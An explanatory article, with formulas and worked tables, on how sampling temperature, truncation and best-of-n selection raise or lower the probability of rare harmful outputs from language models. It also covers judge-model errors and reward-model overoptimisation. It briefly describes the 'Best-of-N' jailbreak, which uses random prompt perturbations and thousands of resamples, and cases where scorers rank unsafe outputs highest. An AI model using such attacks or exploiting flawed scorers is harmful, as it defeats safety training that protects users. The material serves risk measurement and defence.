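# How best-of-n selection and sampling temperature change the probability of rare language model outputs

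## Output distributions, rare outputs and the two ways of changing them

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a separate routine then picks one, usually at random, so the same prompt can produce many different responses, some common and some very rare. For example, a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in ten thousand tries.

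How often that happens depends on the model and on how developers draw and choose its responses. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely words. Best-of-n selection means drawing several responses to one prompt and returning only the one that a scoring program rates highest. Either can make a rare response many times more or less likely without changing the model itself.

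### From tokens to responses

Practitioners call the pieces tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary the network outputs a number $z_v$, the token's logit. Logits can be negative or large, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

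$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A token whose logit is 4.6 higher than another's is about 99 times as probable, whatever the two values are. Every token gets a probability above zero.

In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) compares drawing a token to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, where each token has a piece as long as its probability. The token that the dart hits is added to the text, the network computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until a special end token is drawn. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities each token had when it was drawn.

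Suppose a model has only four possible responses to the prompt "How do I clean a bathtub?", each two tokens long (the second "token" is really a phrase). The scores in the last column come from an imaginary scoring program and are not used until later.

| Response | First token | Second token | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Use / dish soap | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| B: Use / baking soda | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.6 |
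| C: Mix / baking soda and water | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1.8 |
| D: Mix / bleach and vinegar | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −3.0 |

The probability column shows the output distribution, which is the probability that the model assigns to each possible response to one fixed prompt. Response D is harmful because mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas. The harm probability, $p$, is the probability that one sampled response to the prompt is harmful, and here it is 1 in 10,000.

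Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so every individual response is improbable, including the most ordinary one. If the most likely token had probability 0.45 at each step, a ten-token response made only of those tokens would turn up about once in 2,900 draws. A "rare output" therefore nearly always means a rare kind of output, and $p$ is the sum of the tiny probabilities of all the harmful wordings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the elicitation probability and uses it for any behaviour that an evaluator cares about. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that many prompts have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, even prompts that the model refuses on most tries.

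The running example from here on is a prompt with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and truncation

Temperature is a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Sampling at $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between logits, which moves probability from improbable tokens to probable ones, and temperatures above 1 shrink the gaps. In the bathtub example, the odds of "Use" against "Mix" are 99 to 1 at temperature 1, 9,801 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and about 10 to 1 at temperature 2.

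As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. It returns response A every time, so a developer who tests the bathtub prompt this way will never see response D. Because greedy decoding considers only the next token at each step, a longer response built this way may not be the most probable one overall.

Truncation deletes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The common rules (top-k, top-p and min-p) differ in where they put the cutoff. Aboulalaâ gives the usual reason for truncating. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing at least one over 500 tokens is practically 1, and everything after it builds on the mistake. But truncation can also remove harmless outputs. In the bathtub example, a rule that dropped every token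 below 2% would remove "Mix", and the harmless response C would disappear along with D.

### Reward models and best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection needs a scorer, and the scorer is often a reward model: a program that has learned to stand in for human judgement. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In one of their examples, the question is who the president of South Africa is, and the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa while the other names Jacob Zuma. Training then fits a score $r$ to many such choices, under the assumption that the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is

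$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A score gap of 2 thus predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so a score of 1.8 means nothing by itself. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ responses independently from a model's output distribution, called the reference distribution, scores each one and returns the response with the highest score. It therefore cannot produce anything that the model could not already have produced, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Whether it finds a rare response depends on that response's original probability and on $n$. Changing the temperature to any $T$ above 0 also adds no new responses, and every possible response keeps some probability. Greedy decoding and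 truncation, however, can reduce a response's probability to zero.

With the scores in the table and $n = 16$, best-of-n selects response C whenever it is among the candidates, which happens about 15% of the time, compared with 1% for a single draw. Response D has the lowest score, so best-of-n selects it only if all sixteen candidates are D, which has probability $10^{-64}$. In general, how much a response's probability changes depends on how much of the reference distribution scores below it.

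### Improbable outputs and extreme scores

Statisticians call the far ends of a distribution its tails. For language models, the word can mean either the outputs with low probability or the outputs with very high or very low scores, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Responses C and D are both improbable, but C has the highest score of the four and D has the lowest.

A different reward model could score these outputs differently. One that gives higher scores to confident, specific instructions regardless of the chemistry might give D a score of 2.5, the highest in the table. Another might give it 0.8, between B and A. The probability of D in one draw is 1 in 10,000 in every case, but best-of-n selection would make D far more common with the first of these reward models and far rarer with the original one. The effect of temperature does not depend on the scores.

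Measurements on ordinary text support the separation. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), people rated responses with a wide range of model probabilities. Average quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell, because the most probable texts tended to be repetitive or nonsensical. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports a related pattern for mathematical and common-sense questions. Extremely improbable answers were mostly wrong, so excluding answers below a minimum probability helped, but raising the minimum beyond a certain level brought little further gain.

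So improbable responses are worse on average, at least when they are extremely improbable, but the relation is loose and reverses among the most probable responses. Both studies measured quality rather than harm, so they give no reason to assume that a rare harmful response will get a low score.

### Returning one response or counting them all

Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ responses, shows the user one and discards the other $n-1$, including any harmful ones among them. Repeated sampling also draws $n$ responses, but every response counts, so a single harmful one is enough for a failure. This is the case when an attacker keeps resubmitting the same request, or when a company's model answers the same question for thousands of people.

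The probability of at least one harmful response in $n$ independent draws is $1 - (1-p)^n$, which can only rise with $n$. Under best-of-n selection, a larger $n$ may raise or lower the probability that the selected response is harmful, depending on the scorer. In the bathtub example, a set of sixteen draws contains response D about 16 times in 10,000. Each of these cases is a failure under repeated sampling, but best-of-16 with the scores in the table selects D in practically none of them.

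In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the training. Llama-3.1-8B looked quite safe when it gave one greedy response per request, answering 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase comes from repetition and some from switching from greedy decoding to random sampling, but these figures alone don't show how much comes from each.

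Safety researchers also use "Best-of-N" for an attack, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes among its tests. The attacker makes random character-level changes to a prompt, draws up to 10,000 responses and looks for the most harmful one. In this report's terms, the attack is repeated sampling rather than best-of-n selection, because the attacker needs only one success.

### Small probabilities at large scale

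Angell and colleagues illustrate the effect of scale with a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average. In a footnote, they treat this average as the probability of at least one harmful output, but the two are close only when the average is well below 1. Here the probability is about 63%, so roughly one day in three has no harmful outputs and some days have two or three.

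Actual volumes are much larger. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If one message in a million led to a harmful output, 2.5 billion messages a day would lead to 2,500 harmful outputs a day.

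That last number assumes that every message carries the same risk, which is plainly false. Most messages are about recipes or spreadsheets, and $p$ belongs to one prompt at a time. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability $p_i$ and write the chance of at least one bad output as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

They observe that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce a harmful output. A million queries a day could average one harmful output because each has a probability $p$ = 1 in 1,000,000 of producing one, or because 1,000 of them have $p$ = 1 in 1,000 and the rest have $p$ = 0.

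Jones and colleagues also note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. In the running example, a test of 1,000 samples would contain no harmful responses about 90% of the time, while a million samples from the same prompt would contain about 100.

### Who decides what is harmful

Reading 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests is impractical for people, so researchers use a judge model, usually a language model, to label each response as harmful or not. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above. Every measured harm probability therefore depends on both the model being tested and the judge.

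Judges agreed with people closely in one study and poorly in another. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a GPT-4.1 judge matched the majority of three human annotators on whether a response was unsafe for 93.8% of 225 query–response pairs. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people checked 6,642 responses to attacks, all flagged as harmful by a version of the StrongREJECT judge (the family that Angell and colleagues used). By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 of the responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper's printed percentages for harmful and harmless are swapped.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance.

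The test was hard because it excluded every response the first judge had passed as safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy over all responses would therefore be higher. But when harm is rare, the flagged responses determine the estimate.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate and the rate that a judge reports. Let $s$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then

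$$\text{measured rate} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

When $p$ is tiny, the second term dominates. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Pinterest, where they estimate how many views go to content that breaks the rules (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

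The running example is ten times rarer than that. With $f$ still at 0.1% and a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses, the measured rate is about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and 11 of every 12 flags are false. Measuring such a $p$ directly would require a judge with a false positive rate well below 1 in 10,000 on the responses in question. A check on 225 pairs cannot show that, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000 would still make no errors on 225 harmless responses about 80% of the time.

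## How best-of-n selection reweights responses

A response's score quantile, $u$, is the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below it. A response at $u = 0.9$ outscores 90% of what the model would produce without selection. The factor by which selection changes a response's probability depends only on $u$ and $n$.

### The weight at each score quantile

Suppose first that scores are continuous, so that two candidates never tie. The quantile of a single draw is then uniform between 0 and 1: 30% of draws land in the bottom 30% of scores, and so on. Best-of-$n$ selection returns the candidate with the highest quantile. That quantile is below $u$ only if all $n$ candidates are below $u$, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating $u^n$ gives the density of the returned quantile. Since the density for a single draw is 1 everywhere, a response at quantile $u$ becomes

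$$w_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

times as likely. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n distribution the same way, as the reference distribution multiplied by this weight. The formula also has a plain reading. The response has $n$ chances to appear among the candidates, and if it appears, the other $n-1$ candidates must all score lower.

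| Score quantile $u$ | Weight at $n=4$ | Weight at $n=16$ | Weight at $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | $1.6 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.56 | $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 37 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |

Setting the weight equal to 1 gives the break-even quantile, $u^* = n^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is about 0.63 for $n=4$, 0.83 for $n=16$ and 0.95 for $n=100$. Selection makes responses above this quantile more likely and those below it less likely. With 16 candidates, 83% of single draws fall below the break-even point, but only 5% of selected responses do, so selection moves 78% of the probability from below the break-even point to above it. This share is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the formula for it in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*,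 is equivalent to $u^* - (u^*)^n$.

Increasing $n$ can make a high-scoring response less likely. At the 90th percentile, the weight rises to about 3.9 when $n$ is 9 or 10, then drops below 1 at $n=35$. At $n=100$ it is 0.003, because the sample almost always contains a better candidate. The weight at quantile $u$ peaks near $n = 1/(1-u)$. A harmful response that scores well without being the best can therefore become more common when a developer goes from one candidate to ten, and nearly vanish at a hundred.

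### Exact probabilities for separate responses

A language model has separate responses rather than a continuum of them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution for this case, assuming a finite number of responses and no tied scores. The dart line used earlier for tokens, running from 0 to 1, works here too, with whole responses arranged from lowest score to highest. Each candidate is one dart, and best-of-n selection returns the response whose piece contains the rightmost dart. If a response's piece runs from $a$ to $b$, its new probability is

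$$b^n - a^n$$

This equals the integral of $n\,u^{n-1}$ from $a$ to $b$, so the response's factor is just the average weight over its piece. For the bathtub prompt with the original scores and $n=16$, the results are:

| Response | Piece of the line | One draw | Best of 16 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: bleach and vinegar | 0 to 0.0001 | 0.0001 | $10^{-64}$ | $10^{-60}$ |
| B: baking soda | 0.0001 to 0.2971 | 0.297 | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
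| A: dish soap | 0.2971 to 0.9901 | 0.693 | 0.853 | 1.2 |
| C: baking soda and water | 0.9901 to 1 | 0.0099 | 0.147 | 14.9 |

Response B is harmless and quite common, but its probability falls nearly to zero because sixteen draws almost never consist only of B and D. Response C becomes 14.9 times as likely, rather than 16 times, because some sets of sixteen contain it more than once and only one copy can be returned. If several responses tie and the program breaks ties at random, they share one piece of the line and their probabilities change by the same factor.

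### Limits for any harmful set

Now take any set of harmful responses with total probability $p$. The selected response can be harmful only if at least one candidate is harmful, and it must be harmful if all of them are. With independent draws, this gives

$$p^n \;\le\; \Pr(\text{selected response is harmful}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

The limits hold for every rule that picks one of $n$ independent draws, whether the choice is made by a reward model, by a person or at random, because the argument doesn't depend on scores.

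*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) proves the factor-of-$n$ cap for every set of responses. For any set $A$, the proof writes the probability that the selected response is in $A$ as a sum over the $n$ positions, where each term is the probability that the candidate in that position is in $A$ and is selected. Each term is at most the reference probability of $A$, so the sum is at most $n$ times that probability. This weaker limit requires each candidate to come from the reference distribution, but the candidates don't have to be independent.

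Best-of-n selection reaches the lower limit when every harmful response scores below every harmless one, and the upper limit when every harmful response scores higher. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) construct a two-output example that reaches the upper limit exactly, in which the unsafe output has a small probability $p$ and the higher score. They point out that about $1/p$ candidates are enough to make the unsafe output likely. At $p$ = 1 in 10,000, the probability of returning it is 63% with 10,000 candidates and 95% with 30,000.

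The upper limit is also the probability of a failure under repeated sampling. Best-of-n selection is therefore never riskier than repeated sampling, and the two are equally risky when the scorer always ranks harmful responses above harmless ones.

When a harm is rare enough and $n$ is modest, the cap keeps the probability of returning a harmful response low. Angell and colleagues found queries whose harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. If about 1 in 10,000 responses to such a query is harmful, even the worst possible scorer choosing among sixteen candidates returns a harmful response less than 0.2% of the time.

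But the cap depends on how the candidates are generated. Some systems choose among $n$ continuations after each block of text and extend the one selected, a method that Beirami and colleagues also analyse. Each choice can multiply a response's probability by up to $n$, and these factors compound. Ten rounds of choosing the best of four could raise the probability by a factor of up to $4^{10}$, about a million, as long as it stays below 1.

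Another variant, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, has no fixed $n$ and keeps drawing responses until one reaches a chosen score. If a fraction $w$ of the reference distribution reaches that score, every response that does so becomes $1/w$ times as likely. This factor equals the average number of draws, just as the largest factor in best-of-n equals $n$.

### The running example with sixteen candidates

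Between the two limits, the result depends on where the harmful responses score:

$$\Pr(\text{selected response is harmful}) = p \times \text{average of } n\,u^{n-1} \text{ over harmful responses}$$

This average weights each harmful response in proportion to its reference probability. For $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and $n = 16$, a few simple cases cover the range.

| Where harmful responses score | Average weight | Probability after selection |
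|---|---|---|
| Below all harmless responses | $10^{-60}$ | $10^{-64}$ |
| Near the median | 0.0005 | about 5 in 100 million |
| Spread out like all other responses | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Near the 90th percentile | 3.3 | 3.3 in 10,000 |
| Above all harmless responses | almost 16 | about 1.6 in 1,000 |

Best-of-n selection can make harmful responses rarer even if the scorer doesn't detect harm. If harmful responses score at the median, selecting the best of sixteen candidates cuts their probability about 2,000-fold. If the score is independent of harm, selection leaves $p$ unchanged.

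But the formula averages the weights, and that average can be very different from the weight at the average quantile. Suppose that 99% of the harmful probability sits at the median and 1% at the very top. The median part contributes almost nothing, while the top part contributes $0.01 \times 16 = 0.16$. The harm probability then falls about sixfold instead of 2,000-fold, and nearly every harmful response selected comes from the top 1%. A developer who measured only the typical score of harmful responses would miss this. The section "When the scorer favours harmful responses" discusses how such high scores arise.

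### KL divergence and its formula

Researchers usually describe the strength of selection with one number, the KL divergence from the reference distribution. For each selected response, take the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changed, then average over selected responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Using the weight for continuous scores,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n\,u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log u\,du$$

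The last integral equals $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 3.62 for $n=100$. Because it grows logarithmically with $n$, large values require many candidates. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats, roughly where the true objective typically began to fall in OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs.

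Researchers used the formula well before anyone examined it closely for language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used a reward model to pick the best of $N$ machine-written summaries, lists KL values "computed analytically" from it. OpenAI's 2022 post states that the distribution must have no point masses, meaning no single outcome with a probability above zero. Language models never meet this condition, but that hardly matters when every response is very improbable. Beirami and colleagues list six papers, including these two, that gave the formula as the exact KL divergence.

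They disproved the formula using a model with two equally likely outputs, one scored above the other. As $n$ grows, the probability that best-of-n selection returns the higher-scoring output rises from 1/2 toward 1. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

What Beirami and colleagues proved is that the formula is an upper bound for discrete outputs. Consider a response whose piece of the line runs from $a$ to $b$. Its contribution to the true KL divergence is on the left below, and the contribution of the same stretch to the continuous formula is on the right:

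$$(b^n-a^n)\log\frac{b^n-a^n}{b-a} \;\le\; \int_a^b n\,v^{n-1}\log\!\left(n\,v^{n-1}\right)dv$$

The two sides differ by $b^n-a^n$ times the KL divergence between two distributions on the piece, one with density proportional to $n\,v^{n-1}$ and the other uniform. KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds for every piece. Summing over the pieces gives the true KL on the left and $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the right.

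Mroueh derived the same bound in a way that shows why the actual KL divergence can be smaller, and that also covers infinite sets of outputs and some scorers that produce ties. The winning dart's quantile has a KL divergence of exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from a single dart's. Converting quantiles to responses merges all the points within a piece into one response, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. The formula is exact for responses if this conversion merges nothing.

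Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ when no response has a probability above $\delta$. For a long essay, $\delta$ is tiny, so the formula is nearly exact at ordinary $n$. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. When Gemma 9B IT was given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates. In the bathtub example, the true KL at $n=16$ is 0.57 nats, less than a third of the formula's 1.84. Published comparisons that plot reward against the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n selection drifts from the reference model, which makes the method look worse than it is.

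### Win rate

KL measures the cost of selection, and the usual measure of its benefit is the win rate. This is the probability that a selected response outscores a fresh single draw from the reference distribution. Given a selected response at quantile $u$, that probability is $u$ itself, so with continuous scores the win rate is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n\,u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If we draw $n+1$ responses and set one aside as the fresh draw, it is the best with probability $1/(n+1)$. Otherwise the best-of-n response wins, so its win rate is $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for $n=4$, 94% for $n=16$ and 99% for $n=100$. For discrete outputs, Beirami and colleagues prove that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound, counting ties as half a win. In the coin example, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

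Gui and colleagues asked whether another way of reweighting responses could win more often at the same KL divergence. The best possible weight is proportional to $e^{cu}$ for some constant $c$. Its win rate is less than one percentage point higher than that of best-of-n selection at $n=2$, and the gap is even smaller at larger $n$. This is a strong argument for best-of-n selection if win rate and KL are the right measures. However, the scorer that selects the response also determines the win rate, so 94% at $n=16$ doesn't mean that people would prefer the selected response 94% of the time.

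### Why a KL budget does not limit rare events

With continuous scores, the KL divergence and the win rate depend only on $n$. At $n=16$, they are 1.84 nats and 94% whether the scorer ranks every harmful response last or first. In the running example, the probability of a harmful response is $10^{-64}$ if the scorer ranks them last and 1.6 in 1,000 if it ranks them first.

A rare output can become several times more common while the KL increases only slightly. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. Raising $n$ from 16 to 100 increases the KL only from 1.33 to 1.41 nats, but it raises the probability of the rare output from 0.16% to 1.0%.

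In both examples, best-of-n selection at least keeps the factor-of-$n$ cap. A limit on KL by itself provides no such cap. Take an event with reference probability $q$ and ask what it costs to raise its probability to $\alpha$. The cheapest way is to multiply every response in the event by $\alpha/q$ and every other response by $(1-\alpha)/(1-q)$, which costs

$$\mathrm{KL} = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

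Let $q$ be one in a billion and $\alpha$ be 10%. The first term is $0.1 \times \log(10^8)$, or 1.84 nats, and the second is about $-0.09$, for a total of 1.75. This is less than the KL of best-of-16, which is 1.84 nats and would allow an $\alpha$ slightly above 10%. So a distribution with no more KL from the reference than best-of-16 can make a one-in-a-billion event about 100 million times as likely. Best-of-16 itself can make the event at most 16 times as likely, and best-of-n would need about 105 million candidates to raise its probability to 10%.

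The reason is that KL averages logarithms. The logarithm of 100 million is only 18.4, and the average counts it for just the 10% of responses that fall in the event. Even a one-in-$10^{18}$ event could reach about 5% with the same KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates this KL as $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$ when $\alpha$ is small but much larger than $q$. The paper also shows that extreme rarity can require a large KL. It describes a search for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one found had a probability of roughly $10^{-582}$ under the chat model Llama 2. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would require a KL of 13.35 nats. By the formula, best-of-n selection with 1.7 million candidates has about the same KL, but it would practically never return that sequence.

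Other divergences give limits between those of a KL budget and the factor-of-$n$ cap. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the reference distribution, of the squared difference between each response's factor and 1, so large factors count far more than they do in KL. Mroueh bounds this divergence by $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ for best-of-n selection, which is 7.26 at $n=16$. Wachi and colleagues prove that a distribution with chi-squared divergence $c$ from the reference can raise an event's probability $q$ by at most $\sqrt{c\,q(1-q)}$. The table compares the highest probability an event can reach under each limit.

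| Reference probability | Picking one of 16 draws | Chi-squared budget of 7.26 | KL budget of 1.84 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.7% | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.27% | 17% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% | 0.0085% | 10% |

Each entry in the last two columns is the worst case over all distributions within the budget, and most of those distributions are far from it. At 1.84 nats, Gui and colleagues' optimal weight has a maximum of about 17, almost the same as best-of-16's. But they warn that policies with equal KL may behave very differently, and in their experiments response length varied widely without a matching change in estimated KL.

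Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one method that could approach the worst case. Its ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so the size of the score matters as well as its rank. If one-in-a-billion responses score about $18.5\beta$ above the rest, the ideal solution returns them 10% of the time. Best-of-n selection uses only the rank, so it would return them equally often whatever the size of the gap.

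Kwa and colleagues prove an even more extreme result for heavy-tailed scores, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target average score and any KL divergence limit above zero, some distribution reaches the target while staying within the limit. It does so by giving a tiny amount of extra probability to responses with enormous scores. Best-of-$n$ selection cannot do this, because it can raise the average of a non-negative score by at most a factor of $n$.

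If an outcome is impossible under the reference distribution, a KL limit guarantees that it stays impossible, because *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) observes that this holds for any distribution with finite KL divergence from the reference. A limit on total variation doesn't guarantee even this. For language models the guarantee covers very little, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a response can be possible but still too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. The factor-of-$n$ cap keeps such a response unlikely, whereas a KL budget may not.

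## When the scorer favours harmful responses

Best-of-n selection returns a harmful response when the highest-scoring harmful candidate beats the highest-scoring harmless one. Only each group's highest score matters, so the selected response can come from a group with a low average score.

A scorer can rank harmful responses near the top for at least two reasons. First, it may measure something other than safety. A reward model that has learned to recognise helpfulness may give its highest score to a complete, well-organised answer to a dangerous question. Second, it may make large errors, because reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and sometimes score a response far too high. The more candidates there are, the more likely best-of-n is to select one of these overrated responses.

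### Early measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise responses for a reward model's score before their true quality falls. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled. They then used a proxy to select responses and scored those responses with the gold model.

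As $n$ grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to a single draw followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the gold score peaked at $n = 32$ (2.5 nats), for instance, best-of-n would be no better than a single draw by about $n = 60{,}000$ (10 nats). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 as a test of its predictions.

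Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 128 test prompts and 8,192 responses to each. They found that the highest gain over all values of $n$ grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, squaring the number of comparisons would raise it by only 41%.

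Why does the gold score fall at all? The obvious explanation is noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy score rises by one point, the expected gold score rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. This explains why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why it would fall, because the fraction of the gain that is real is always positive. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides noise was involved.

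### Which errors reach the top

One answer is that the scorer's error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only responses that score above a threshold, which is close to best-of-n selection with a large $n$. They assumed that the error is independent of true quality. If the error has a heavy enough tail compared with quality, the average quality of the responses kept returns to that of an ordinary response as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

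Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend this to the case where quality is bounded, and their analysis shows the mechanism. Consider two responses whose true quality differs by one point, and ask how much more likely the better one is to reach a very high score $s$. The answer is a ratio of error densities:

| Error distribution | Advantage at $s = 4$ | Advantage at higher scores | Quality of the selected response as $n$ grows |
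|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 33 times | keeps growing | approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 2.7 times | stays at 2.7 | levels off above average |
| Density falling as $x^{-4}$ | 3.2 times | shrinks towards 1 (1.04 at $s = 100$) | returns to average |

The numbers compare a response of quality 1 with one of quality 0. With a heavy-tailed error, an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error, so it provides almost no information about quality.

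However, heavy tails are not easy to find in actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. They take this as evidence that the errors are light-tailed too. Their result for light tails also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they warn that this is probably not the case.

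That assumption matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than picking at random if the size of the errors depends on quality. As $n$ grows, the quality of the selected response approaches whichever quality level has the largest error variance. If the scorer is least reliable on the worst responses, the selected response will be one of the worst when $n$ is large enough. They call this result "scale beats shift". A difference in mean score between two quality levels changes the log odds that a response with score $s$ came from one rather than the other in proportion to $s$, whereas a difference in spread changes them in proportion to $s^2$, so the difference in spread has the larger effect when $s$ is high enough.

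Ordinary tests of reward models can miss this problem. In one of the simulations where best-of-n selection eventually failed, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### A contest between two maxima

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study the competition for the highest score between correct and incorrect responses to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. If a single response is correct with probability $p$, a set of $n$ candidates contains about $np$ correct responses and $n(1-p)$ incorrect ones. Selection succeeds when at least one correct response scores higher than every incorrect one.

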